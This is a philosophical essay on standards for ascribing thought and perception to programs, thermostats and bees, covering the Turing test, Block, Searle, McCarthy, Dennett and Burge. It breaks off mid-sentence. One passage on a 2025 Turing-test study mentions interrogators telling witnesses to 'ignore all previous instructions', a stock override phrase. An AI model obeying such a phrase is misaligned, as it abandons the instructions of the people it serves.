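# When does software think or perceive? Standards for programs, insects and simple machines

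## The question, and a small program to test it on

Philosophers of mind, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about when it is right to say that a system thinks or perceives. Some look only at behaviour. Others require inner states that represent things in the world, reasoning with concepts, or some knowledge of one's own mind. The dispute is old, but it has intensified since software began to hold conversations, write programs and alter its own code. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that some observers credit such software with human-like capacities while others see shallow pattern matching, and they trace this disagreement to deeper ones about what language and cognition are.

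A much simpler program shows how little the usual vocabulary settles. The self-editing thermostat program controls the heating in one room, and this is all of it:

```python
import os, sys, time
from house import read_temperature, set_heater

GOAL = 19.0
THRESHOLD = 19.0
log = []

while True:
    t = read_temperature()
    log.append(t)
    set_heater(t < THRESHOLD)
    time.sleep(60)
    if len(log) == 1440:
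        shortfall = GOAL - sum(log) / 1440
        if shortfall > 0:
            source = open(__file__).read()
            old = f"THRESHOLD = {THRESHOLD}"
            new = f"THRESHOLD = {THRESHOLD + shortfall:.1f}"
            open(__file__, "w").write(source.replace(old, new, 1))
        os.execv(sys.executable, [sys.executable, __file__])
```

Once a minute the program reads the temperature, adds the reading to a log, and switches the heater on if the reading is below 19.0 °C. Each night it works out the day's average. Suppose the average was 18.6, which is 0.4 below the goal of 19.0. The program then opens its own source file, finds the line that sets the threshold, changes 19.0 to 19.4, and restarts from the altered file.

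This eighteen-line program inspects its own code, decides from a log whether to change that code, and modifies itself so that it behaves differently the next day. All three descriptions are literally true, but hardly anyone would conclude that the program thinks. The same descriptions therefore can't prove, on their own, that a much larger program thinks. The proof would have to include something about how the larger program inspects, decides and modifies, and we need a few definitions to say what that might be.

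### Representation, belief and desire

A representation is an inner state that stands for something and can be correct or incorrect about it. Its accuracy conditions are the way the world must be for it to be correct. The number stored as `t` in the program might be a representation. When `t` is 18.6, its accuracy condition would be that the room is at 18.6 °C. If the afternoon sun heats the sensor, the number will be wrong.

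It is harder to say whether it is wrong for the program or only for the people who rely on the program. In *Perception* (2014), the philosopher Tyler Burge separates a strict notion of representation, on which accuracy conditions are part of a state's nature, from looser notions that require only information, causation or function. The program has at least sensory registration, meaning a state that varies reliably with a stimulus without representing anything as being some way.

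Error also matters for a practical reason. Miłkowski argues in *Representationalism and Rationality* that misrepresentation is necessary for learning from mistakes. The program adjusts itself after a cold day, which looks like learning of a sort, but no line of it compares the sensor's reading with anything that could show the reading is false. If the sensor jams at 18.6, the program will raise its threshold by 0.4 every night, to 19.4, 19.8, 20.2 and so on, with the heater permanently on.

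In everyday life, we explain actions mostly by beliefs and desires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* distinguishes the two by direction of fit. A belief is supposed to fit the world, and is true or false. A desire is satisfied if the world comes to match it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Mental Representation*, theorists draw a similar distinction for simpler representations, between indicative content, which informs, and imperative content. So the temperature reading looks a little like a belief and the goal of 19.0 a little like a desire.

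The reading is only slightly like a belief. The entry on belief in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a belief's role by what typically causes it (evidence), what it typically causes (action that would satisfy the believer's desires if the belief were true), and how it interacts with other mental states, mainly as a premise in reasoning. The reading has a suitable cause and controls the heater, but it interacts only with one average and two comparisons.

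Describing belief by its causes and effects is an instance of functionalism, which defines each type of mental state by the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple example, in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to cause anxiety, wincing, the belief that something is wrong with the body and the desire to be rid of the state. On this account, anything in a state with that role is in pain, whether neurons or silicon fill the role. Behaviourists had earlier tried to define mental states by behaviour alone, but failed because no belief produces a behaviour by itself. Someone who believes that it will rain, for example, takes an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry. A functionalist definition therefore mentions other inner states too. Under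 functionalism, being made of code does not prevent software from having mental states, and whether it has them depends heavily on which role the theorist writes into the definition.

Much of the current argument concerns language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict text and usually train further to follow instructions. On its own, a language model takes in text and produces more text. A scaffold is the ordinary code around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Together they can search files and run and edit programs. The self-editing thermostat program resembles a tiny scaffold with no language model inside it.

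### Too generous and too strict

A definition of thinking can be too generous, including things that plainly do not think, or too strict, excluding things that plausibly do. Ned Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, calls the first failing liberalism and the second chauvinism.

Block uses a machine that sells Coke for ten cents to show what a careless definition might let in. The machine has two states. In its starting state, a dime buys a Coke, while a nickel moves the machine into its other state, where one more nickel buys a Coke. On a crude functionalist reading, the starting state is a desire for a dime and the other state is a desire for a nickel. Block grants that no functionalist would accept this, and the standard reply is that a mind needs a vastly more complex table of states. But Block argues that any version of functionalism strict enough to exclude the mindless cases will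 also exclude creatures that have minds. The theory that functionalism hoped to replace, which identifies each mental state with a type of brain state, is the clearest example of a theory that is too strict, because it denies minds to anything without a brain like ours, however well organised its insides are.

Anyone who wants to keep software out can easily add a requirement, but that passes the test in only one direction. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the general form of the objection, which is that belief and desire require some X that AI systems lack, such as consciousness, free will, concepts or understanding. Any of these may be the right requirement, but each may also exclude creatures that nobody set out to exclude. Donald Davidson held that belief requires language, and on that view human infants have no beliefs.

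Two more test cases help keep both errors in mind. One is an ordinary wall thermostat, in which a strip of metal bends as the room cools and closes a switch. The computer scientist John McCarthy was willing to ascribe beliefs to thermostats, but most people are not, so a standard that includes them needs to be justified. The other is a honeybee, which finds its way to flowers and home again. A standard that denies it any perception needs a strong argument. The self-editing thermostat program is hard to place between these two cases. It does the wall thermostat's job in much the same way, but it can be described in the words people use for sophisticated software.

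Any of these starting verdicts could be revised, and opinion on some of them has already changed. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, much of the classic literature held that thermostats and chess computers have beliefs only in a derivative sense, or only on theories that reduce belief to dispositions. Language models may have beliefs on a wider range of theories, if their capacity to represent turns out to be complex enough.

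### Whether a thinker or perceiver must be conscious

A state is conscious, in the sense used here, if there is something it is like to be in it. Most philosophers hold that thinking does not require consciousness. People keep their beliefs while they sleep. They may also have desires that others notice before they do, and if speaking a language involves knowing its grammar, they cannot consciously access most of that knowledge. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) finds that most theories of belief and desire do not posit a necessary link with consciousness, and cites Timothy Schroeder's summary of the standard view: "a desire is a desire whether it is part of consciousness or not". John Searle disagreed, holding that a mental state must be at least potentially conscious, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A hedonic theory of desire, which ties desire to pleasure, also implies that a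 system that cannot feel anything cannot have desires.

Perception is more contested. Burge argues in *Perception* that consciousness is "neither necessary nor sufficient for perception". He holds that the mark of perception is perceptual constancy, the capacity to represent a colour, size or shape as the same while the stimulation at the sensor changes. He cites evidence that some colour constancy in bumblebees arises in the retina, with almost no processing, at a stage where consciousness is very unlikely. He also cites blindsight, in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of the visual field, yet answer questions about what is there far better than chance.

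Ian Phillips (2018) raises a serious challenge to all of this in *Unconscious Perception Reconsidered*. Experimenters usually establish that someone is unaware of a stimulus by asking them. A person asked "did you see anything?" has to decide how much evidence is enough for a yes, and cautious people say no to a faint or odd experience. If the experimenter then asks "was it on the left or the right?", caution no longer matters, and the same faint experience yields a correct answer. The difference between the two results could be due to perception without awareness or, equally, to dim awareness that went unreported. Phillips calls this the problem of the criterion, and points to measurements on a much-studied blindsight patient, known as GY, that fit the explanation of unreported awareness. He adds that the evidence for constancies in blindsight is poor. Lawrence Weiskrantz, whose book on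 blindsight Burge relies on, wrote in 2002 that he knew of no blindsight study that had tested for them.

Later evidence from people with normal sight shows that the worry about caution is well founded. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, including Phillips, 2025) reports five experiments with 25,000 people, each of whom had a single critical trial. In the first, participants judged which arm of a cross was longer while an unexpected red line appeared off to one side. Of those shown the line, 28.6% said they had noticed nothing unusual, yet 63.6% of these people chose the correct side when asked to pick one, where chance would give 50%. In the fifth experiment, only about 7% of participants shown no extra object claimed to have noticed one, while 29% of those shown one denied it, so the errors leaned heavily towards "no". These results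 establish that "I noticed nothing" is a biased measure, but not that the deniers were dimly aware, since a believer in unconscious perception would also expect them to guess well.

An experimenter can avoid the problem of the criterion by using stimuli so faint or brief that people cannot detect them even when forced to choose. Phillips replies that any remaining effect may then belong to a part of the visual system and not to the person, which is the problem of attribution. In a study by Norman and colleagues, people named the colour of a ring slightly faster when an undetectable disc of the same surface colour had come just before it, even though the lighting had changed in between. The visual system had therefore applied colour constancy to the disc, but the disc only sped up the processing of the ring. An unnoticed stimulus that widens the pupils also makes the next thing easier to see,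 and nobody would say that the person had perceived that stimulus. Together, the two problems leave very little room for a clear case of unconscious perception.

Block has answered that the evidence comes from about 24 experimental methods, and that it is implausible for each to have its own fatal flaw. That would be a strong reply if the flaws were unrelated, but Phillips's dilemma is that the same two flaws recur throughout. Block also concedes that such studies are problematic in a special way, because there is no scientific account of what consciousness is. Better experiments have not settled the dispute so far. *Unconscious Perception of Vernier Offsets*, which used a task designed to remove the bias, found behavioural indications of unconscious perception but no conclusive evidence. In *Studying unconscious processing*, Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues (2025), a large group with differing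 theoretical commitments, offer ten recommendations for improving the methods. Phillips replies in *Better methods won’t achieve consensus in consciousness science* that even if every laboratory adopted them, researchers would still disagree about how the measurements bear on consciousness.

Evidence about bees does not settle the matter either. Burge argues that consciousness should not be part of what perception is, because scientists know that some arthropods perceive but do not know whether they are conscious. Phillips answers that people knew rain was water long before they knew it was H2O, even though it was H2O all along.

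There is no agreed test for consciousness in bees or programs, so the definitions of thinking and perceiving used from here on don't wait for this dispute to be settled and leave open whether consciousness is required. If Phillips's main hypothesis is right, this choice doesn't change the verdict on a bee that meets Burge's standard. The hypothesis is that whatever meets the conditions for perception by a whole individual is thereby conscious, so the bee would still perceive and would also be conscious. The verdict would require consciousness as an extra condition only on another of Phillips's suggestions, that the states psychologists study amount to perception in the ordinary sense only when they are conscious, much as a single atom of gold is arguably not yet a piece of the yellow metal.

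## Standards that look only at what a system does

Some standards define thinking by behaviour alone, which avoids arguments about a system's insides. The best known is the test that Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, proposed in 1950. He meant it to replace the question "can machines think?", which he considered too vague to be worth debating.

### The Turing test

In the Turing test, a human interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, who both try to convince the interrogator that they are the person. The machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably tell them apart. The interrogator may raise almost any subject, so a trick that works on one topic should fail on another. *Large Language Models and the Turing Test* (Rapaport, 2025) quotes Turing's prediction that by the end of the twentieth century people would speak of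 machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a controlled version of the test with 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited online. Each interrogator chatted for five minutes on a split screen with one person and one AI system, then said which was the person. The researchers tested two language models, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with a minimal prompt and with a persona prompt that told it to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak imitation. If interrogators had guessed at random, they would have picked each system as the person 50% of the time. The results over 1,023 games were as follows.

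| System | Games in which the interrogator took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal prompt | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 21% |

With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 convinced interrogators more often than the real people did. The prompt, which included advice about slang, doubled the model's score without changing its parameters. If passing the Turing test were the same as thinking, adding the prompt would have been enough to make the model start thinking.

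The interrogators' methods also limit what a pass can show. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often based their verdicts on matters of style, such as a typo. Some judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something that any AI would know, so a machine has to hide its knowledge to do well. Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few tried it. The experiment is strong evidence that a language model can pass for a stranger in a short chat, but much weaker evidence about reasoning.

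Turing's test is far too strict to be a requirement for thinking, since no insect or human infant could take it. Turing did not intend it as a requirement. He allowed that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and such a machine could fail the test. A honeybee's inability to take the test is therefore not evidence for or against its thinking. The remaining question is whether passing the test is enough to show that something thinks.

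Rapaport describes the difficulty as three claims that cannot all be true: whatever passes the Turing test can think, current language models pass it, and current language models are "stochastic parrots" that do not think. The phrase originally meant a system that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Rapaport thinks that what intelligence really is matters less than whether people consider a model intelligent. That may be right about the social effects of chatbots, but it doesn't settle whether those people are correct.

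### Block's lookup-table machine

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues against the claim that whatever passes the Turing test can think. Block first repairs the standard so that his objection will not depend on a badly run test. Human judges are gullible, so he removes the judge and asks only that the replies be sensible. A thinker might also be paralysed or have a reason to play dumb, so he requires a capacity rather than actual performance. Under the repaired standard, intelligence is "the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of verbal responses" to any verbal input. By intelligence, Block means having thought or reason at all, not being clever. Requiring only a capacity also deals with the odd effect of the persona prompt, which presumably changed what GPT-4.5 did but not what it could do.

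His argument against even this improved standard runs as follows.

1. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of different strings of sentences that fit into an hour's typing is finite.
2. Some of these strings are conversations in which every second sentence is a sensible reply to what came before. A very large team with enough time could, in principle, list them all.
3. A simple machine stores the list. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It carries on like this until the hour is up.
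4. The machine replies sensibly whatever the interrogator types, so it has the capacity that the standard asks for.
5. All it ever does is search a list for a match. In Block's words, it "has the intelligence of a toaster".
6. The capacity is therefore not sufficient for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

Most of the controversy is about step 5. One objection is that every machine owes its intelligence to its programmers, so the lookup machine is no different in this respect. Block replies that if engineers gave a machine general means of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it then showed would be its own. But if the lookup machine makes a clever pun, somebody on the team thought of that exact pun for that point in the conversation.

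*On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) argues that a fair version of the table-lookup example can't rely on sentient beings who act out replies to all possible inputs. Block's team of programmers comes close to breaking that rule. But Block holds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, because its processing would be just as elementary. He admits he can't say what richer processing would have to include.

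*Behaviorism and psychologism* agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, rather than its inner processes. This requires the machine's conversation to differ somewhere from a thinker's. Block tries to remove any difference by having the programmers write down what one particular person, his imaginary Aunt Bertha, would have said. Savova and Peshkin also defend the test, in *Is the Turing Test Good Enough?* As Hector Levesque reports their argument, nobody could fix the right replies in advance, because they depend on a changing natural and social world. Block's answer is that a thinker can be out of date, so the programmers could imitate a castaway who has heard no news for twenty-five years.

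### What the size of the table rules out

The table would be enormous. Block guesses that English has 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, which gives 10^1500 strings. He argues that the size doesn't matter, because the standard is a claim about what intelligence is, and a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim.

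Levesque argues in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) that size matters a great deal. He replaces conversation with a task simple enough to analyse completely. Someone who cannot add sits in a room and receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. The room contains Book A, which has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty levels. The person turns to the chapter given by the first number, then the section given by the second, and so on, until they reach a number of up to twelve digits, which they copy out. This number is always the correct sum, although the person has only looked it up.

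Each of the twenty numbers can take 10^10 values, so Book A needs (10^10)^20 = 10^200 entries. Levesque estimates that the universe has about 10^100 atoms, though the usual estimate is nearer 10^80. Even with his higher figure, each atom would have to store 10^100 entries.

Book B does the same job in a few pages. It has a table of the 100 sums of two single digits, and four short procedures. The simplest looks up a pair of digits in the table. Another uses that lookup to add a digit to a three-digit number, another adds up a column of twenty digits, and the last goes through the columns from right to left and carries. Levesque argues that someone who memorises Book B has really learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition.

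A bigger memory would not let the person produce the sums by lookup alone. Suppose a device stores the sums of all 10^20 pairs of ten-digit numbers, which was about the limit of what anyone could build in 2009. The person would still have to feed in the twenty numbers one at a time and keep track of the carried digits. Levesque points out that this is addition in base 10^10, with a very large table in place of the one that children learn. He concludes that nothing that fits in the physical world could produce the sums without adding, and that faking an unrestricted conversation is even less plausible.

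Levesque's reply shows that the Turing test can still provide evidence. Suppose that an interrogator types four messages, each of which could be any of Block's 10^15 sentences. A table with a stored reply for every possible conversation would need 10^60 branches, but the Earth contains only about 10^50 atoms. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, so it can store replies for at most a tiny fraction of these conversations. When it replies sensibly to a message that nobody has typed before, it must be working out the reply.

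But the reply does not show that behaviour can define thinking. Book A and Book B give the same answers, yet Levesque counts only one of them as adding, because of the procedure inside. He and Block agree that the procedure matters. The addition example also may not extend to thinking. A procedure that takes numbers apart, combines the pieces and always gets the right total is plausibly addition, however strange its method, but nobody has shown that every compact procedure that can hold a conversation is thinking.

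The argument also does not apply to a short or easy test. Block suggests that a hybrid machine with a modest table and tricks like ELIZA's might do as well as an ordinary bored person. ELIZA, using only its tricks, won 23% of the games in 2025.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett favoured including the size limit in the standard. Intelligence would then be the capacity to reply sensibly by a method that avoids an exponential explosion of search, in which each further step of the conversation multiplies the work. Block answers that this standard is no longer purely behavioural, because it places a condition on the process inside. He also finds the condition hard to state correctly. Requiring a thinker to avoid the explosion altogether may exclude human beings, since our own methods may only postpone it, but accepting a long enough postponement may also admit some version of the lookup machine.

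### The Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) offers a counterexample in which the internal process can be arbitrarily sophisticated. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with a set of rules in English. People outside pass in Chinese stories and questions. Following the rules, he matches the symbols by their shapes and passes out other symbols, which are answers as good as a native speaker's. He understands none of it, and a computer running the same program would have nothing that he lacks. He concludes that running a program is never sufficient by itself for understanding. If he is right, passing the Turing test isn't sufficient either, since the room would pass.

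The most common answer, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle responds that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He argues that the whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese.

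McCarthy, in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), compares the man in Searle's Chinese room and the process he carries out to Mr. Hyde and Dr. Jekyll, who share a body. Jekyll may speak Chinese even if Hyde knows none. Levesque says the outcome depends on what is in the book. If it were a thorough manual for translating between Chinese and English, anyone who memorised it would learn Chinese. Searle's argument needs a book that lets someone produce perfect Chinese without learning any. Levesque sees no reason to think such a book is possible, since there isn't even one that lets someone do sums without learning to add.

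Levesque's example weakens Searle's response. A person who has memorised Book B adds without knowing that they are adding, so people can do more by following rules than they are aware of. However, the example does not show that the memorised Chinese program understands anything. Someone can add correctly without knowing what the numerals stand for, but understanding a story about a hamburger seems to require knowing that it is about a hamburger.

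### McCarthy's thermostat

The Turing test gives a single verdict on the whole system, whereas McCarthy preferred to ascribe mental qualities one at a time, as each becomes appropriate. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) distinguishes between legitimate and useful ascriptions. Ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate if it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful if it helps someone understand how the machine is built, predict what it will do, or repair it.

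McCarthy argues that a simple thermostat meets the condition for legitimacy, although nobody needs to describe it in mental terms. It turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature and off when the room is a degree above. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and the goal that the room should be OK. He ascribes no opinion to it about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo, and no beliefs about its own beliefs. It also lacks the concept of "too cold", since the structure of that phrase belongs to our language and not to the thermostat.

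McCarthy also proposes conditions for a good ascription. The beliefs should be reasonably consistent, include some of their own obvious consequences, and change sensibly as new information arrives. The machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals. If two ascriptions explain a machine equally well, the one with fewer beliefs is better, so we should ascribe none to a stone, which neither changes nor acts. McCarthy's standard takes slightly more account of a machine's insides than Turing's does, because it assigns beliefs to inner states. But it sets no requirements on how the machine must produce or store those states, and the quality of an ascription depends mainly on how well it fits the machine's behaviour.

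Describing a program as having beliefs is sometimes useful even to someone who has the complete program, because its current state may be hard to observe and a simulation may run far too slowly to help. McCarthy gives an example from his own house, where the upstairs rooms were too hot. He asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. The cause turned out to be a stuck valve, and neither thermostat was mistaken. An engineer could reason about the self-editing thermostat program in the same way. If its sensor jams at 18.6 °C, "it thinks the room is at 18.6" is a quick and accurate way to explain why the heater never goes off.

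Searle thought such standards were hopeless. The study of the mind, he wrote, starts from such facts as that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, and any theory that denies these facts is false. He held that real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. If a thermostat has beliefs in the same sense as our children do, he argued, then minds are everywhere, and the theory can't explain what distinguishes a mind from a liver.

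In his *Comments*, McCarthy replies that he never said all machines have beliefs. Ascribing beliefs to a system is useful, he says, only when it is the best way to express what someone knows about it, which is not the case for telephones or light switches. A child who hears that a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot learns something true in familiar words. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), McCarthy explains that he chose the thermostat because people can understand it without the concept of belief. He compares it to the number one, with a stone as zero. Nobody would have invented numbers to count single objects, but arithmetic works better with one included.

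Searle says that he is asserting his point, not arguing for it, and whether a verdict about a simple device can refute a whole standard is a separate question. McCarthy's own condition for legitimacy has a more specific weakness. If you learn that a guest believes the room is too cold, you can expect the guest to close a window, borrow a sweater, or politely deny being cold, but if a thermostat has that belief, you can expect only that one switch will close. Ascribing the belief to a thermostat therefore gives you only a small part of the information it gives you about a person, and McCarthy doesn't say how much is enough.

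### The intentional stance and real patterns

Dennett developed a similar idea into a general theory of belief. McCarthy summarises his three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the thing's structure and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we rely on what it is for. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or circuits. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. Someone playing against a chess program can expect it to take an undefended queen without reading its code. On Dennett's view, anything whose behaviour this method predicts richly and reliably has beliefs and desires.

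Dennett (1991) argues in *Real Patterns* that the intentional stance works because it picks up patterns that are really there, so beliefs are more than a convenient fiction. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each either on or off. At every step, an off cell turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, and an on cell stays on only if two or three are. Certain groups of five cells, called gliders, return to the same shape every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. Gliders are not part of the rules, but anyone who knows about them can predict where one will be after a thousand steps on an otherwise empty grid without working out every cell. Dennett counts such a pattern as real because it allows a much shorter description of what happens than a cell-by-cell list. He thinks beliefs and desires are patterns of the same sort in behaviour.

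If any pattern with a short description counts as real, a great many patterns will be real, including useless ones. Dennett makes a related point with the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost. It has the same metaphysical status as a centre of gravity, but scientists are willing to call centres of gravity real because they are good abstract objects, meaning that they are useful in science. Belief would then also owe its standing to its usefulness.

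The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *Invertebrate Minds*, objects that Dennett's standard makes having a mind trivial. We can interpret almost any system as having beliefs and desires, including a thermostat that "wants" the room above 70 °F and "believes" that it has fallen below. For Dennett, whether we should depends on the practical question of how hard it is to explain the behaviour in another way. The intentional stance is useful for predicting what animals do, so virtually every animal counts as having beliefs, and no interesting question remains about which of them do. Carruthers requires beliefs and desires to be distinct, structured states inside the animal that cause its behaviour.

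His objection works better for animals than for thermostats. A thermostat's design explains its behaviour so easily that the intentional stance adds very little, which gives Dennett a reason to treat it as at most a marginal case. But this reason makes the answer depend on who is asking, because a child might find it useful to attribute beliefs to the thermostat even though an engineer with a wiring diagram would not. A bee surely would not lose its beliefs once neuroscientists had fully explained its brain. Dennett can reply that the pattern in the bee's behaviour would exist whether or not anyone needed it. But the same is true of the pattern in the thermostat's behaviour, so he needs another reason why one matters more than the other.

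### Agent or device: putting numbers on the intentional stance

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice of stance into a calculation. They compare two kinds of model of the same system. A device model gives a rule that takes the system from inputs to outputs. An agent model gives a goal, and assumes that the system mostly picks the best available action for reaching it. The observer starts with even odds between the two kinds and watches what the system does. Let D be the probability that the device models, averaged together, gave to the observed outputs, and let G be the same for the agent models. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is an agent is then

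G / (G + D).

In the paper's illustration, a triangle moves around a small grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. There are four agent models, one for each balloon that the triangle might be trying to reach. A device model is a rule for how the triangle moves, given its last move and what is in the square ahead. There are 24 possible situations and four possible moves in each, so there are 4^24, or more than 10^14, possible rules. An insect could take this sort of test, since it only has to move.

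The evidence builds up with each move. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the triangle makes ten moves, and that an agent model gave each a probability of 0.9 while a device model gave each 0.5. The probability of the whole sequence is 0.9^10, or about 0.349, under the agent model and 0.5^10, or about 0.00098, under the device model. The ratio is about 357 to 1, so if the two models were equally likely at the start, the probability that the triangle is an agent is now 357/358, or about 99.7%.

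For an ordinary thermostat in place of the triangle, the rule "on when cold, off when warm" predicts every switch with probability 1. If the agent model still gives each switch a probability of only 0.9, ten switches favour the device model by about 2.9 to 1. After a hundred switches the odds are more than 37,000 to 1.

The agent model predicts the thermostat less well than the device model only because it is assumed to be sometimes wrong. A perfectly rational agent that wanted the room close to the set temperature would make the same switches, so the two models would predict equally well however long anyone watched. Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat "on the knife edge" because the two descriptions of it are about equally simple. They find a falling stone easy to classify as a device, because saying that it "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, which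 Newton's laws predict directly. At the other extreme is the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves. It only reacts to the board, but a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

A device model can predict every output of the self-editing thermostat program with certainty, although the program might look more like an agent than a wall thermostat does because it changes its own rule to reach a goal. On the first day, the rule "heater on below 19.0" predicts all 1,440 outputs. If that day was cold, the program raises its threshold to 19.4, and from then on the fixed rule is wrong whenever the reading is between 19.0 and 19.4. An agent model with the goal of a 19.0 °C average does better than the fixed rule because it predicts more heating after a cold day. But a device model may use the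 whole history of inputs, so it can include the nightly correction and avoid the fixed rule's errors.

The two models make different predictions in mild weather. The program can raise its threshold but has no instruction for lowering it, so by the end of a hard winter the threshold might be 20.0. On a spring day when the room would stay above 19.0 without any heating, the program still switches the heater on at 19.5. An agent that wanted an average of 19.0 would leave it off. If the agent model gives a probability of 0.9 to leaving the heater off, it gives only 0.1 to what the program does. After ten such minutes, the likelihood ratio is 10^10 to 1 in favour of the device model.

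On this standard the program is a device, even though it modifies itself. The agent model could still fit its behavior if the program's goal changed each time it edited its file. Orseau and colleagues allow an agent to change its goal, since people often do, but they set the probability of a change at step t at only 1/(t + 1). A change at the end of the first day would therefore reduce the agent model's probability by a factor of 1,441, and each later change would reduce it by a larger factor. The device model's probability is reduced only once, because its rule is a line or two longer.

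A large language model could easily count as an agent, for the same reason as AlphaGo, because "It is trying to pass for a human" is a shorter description than 405 billion parameters. But the result depends on how complexity is measured. Only the goal counts towards the length of an agent model, so planning adds nothing to it, while a device model has to spell everything out. Orseau and colleagues note that, with one natural way of weighting the models, this could make everything look like an agent. They suggest penalising the length of the goal more heavily, for example by doubling it. That may be a sensible correction, but an observer can't work out from the behaviour how large it should be.

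The calculation improves on the loose idea that anything we can describe as an agent is one, because it compares agent models with device models. It measures which description fits the observed behaviour more economically. It is not a causal test of whether the system would have acted differently if its actions had had different consequences. Because it uses only inputs and outputs, Block's objection applies to it in full. If his lookup machine gave exactly the replies that Aunt Bertha would have given, every model would assign the same probabilities to both sets of replies, and the calculation would rate the machine and Aunt Bertha as equally likely to be agents.

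## Perceiving as opposed to detecting

Unlike the behavioural standards, Burge's standard for perception depends on what happens between a system's sensors and its estimate of its surroundings. He developed it in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) to distinguish perceiving from merely detecting. A bacterium that swims away from heat only detects the heat, while a person who sees a box across a room perceives the box. Burge accepts that anatomy shows a continuum from an amoeba's sensitivity to light to human vision, but he argues that the psychology of vision reveals a real division between detecting and perceiving.

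### From registration to perception

Vision begins with sensory registration. In *Reply to Block*, Burge (2014) holds that a state that registers a stimulus must vary reliably with it, be caused by it and have the function of correlating with it, but that accuracy conditions are not part of the state's nature. For example, warmth changes the shape of receptors in the membrane of the bacterium *E. coli*. The receptors set off a chain of chemical reactions that make the bacterium more likely to change direction where it is too hot or too cold. This explanation is complete without saying that the receptors "represent" the temperature, though a biologist can describe them that way.

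Vision needs more than registration, because the light that reaches the eye doesn't determine what the viewer is looking at. The image on the retina is flat, and infinitely many arrangements of objects, at different sizes and distances, could produce it. Brightness is also ambiguous, because the light coming from a surface depends on both how much light falls on it and how much it reflects. White paper in the shade and grey paper in the sun can send the same amount of light to the eye. Burge calls this the underdetermination problem.

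The visual system overcomes the problem by favouring causes that are common in the animal's surroundings. Ganson, Bronner and Kerr, in *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content*, illustrate this with a theory of how people see shades of grey. According to the theory, the visual system treats the brightest surface in view as white. The person doesn't know this rule or reason from it. For Burge, a visual system follows such principles only in the sense that the planets follow Kepler's laws.

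The result is perceptual constancy, and here accuracy conditions become useful in explanation. If nothing in a scene is lighter than mid-grey, the rule makes mid-grey look white. A psychologist can explain this illusion by saying that the visual system attributed whiteness to a grey surface because an assumption that usually works was false here. The same assumption explains why people get most surfaces right. Calling the mistake an illusion assumes that perception can get a surface right or wrong.

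Burge concludes that constancies are sufficient for perception and conjectures that they are also necessary. On his view, human smell is only registration because it has no constancies. His standard doesn't require language, concepts or reasoning, so infants and many animals can meet it.

Burge also refuses to define accuracy as usefulness. An animal whose predator alarm goes off too often may live longer than one whose alarm is always right, especially if the false alarms keep it strong and agile. The alarm then serves its biological function well even though it is often wrong, so he thinks a state's biological function can't by itself give the state accuracy conditions.

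### A program with size constancy

The angle that an object takes up in the field of view depends on both its width and its distance. If an object of width w faces the viewer at distance D, and spans an angle θ, then

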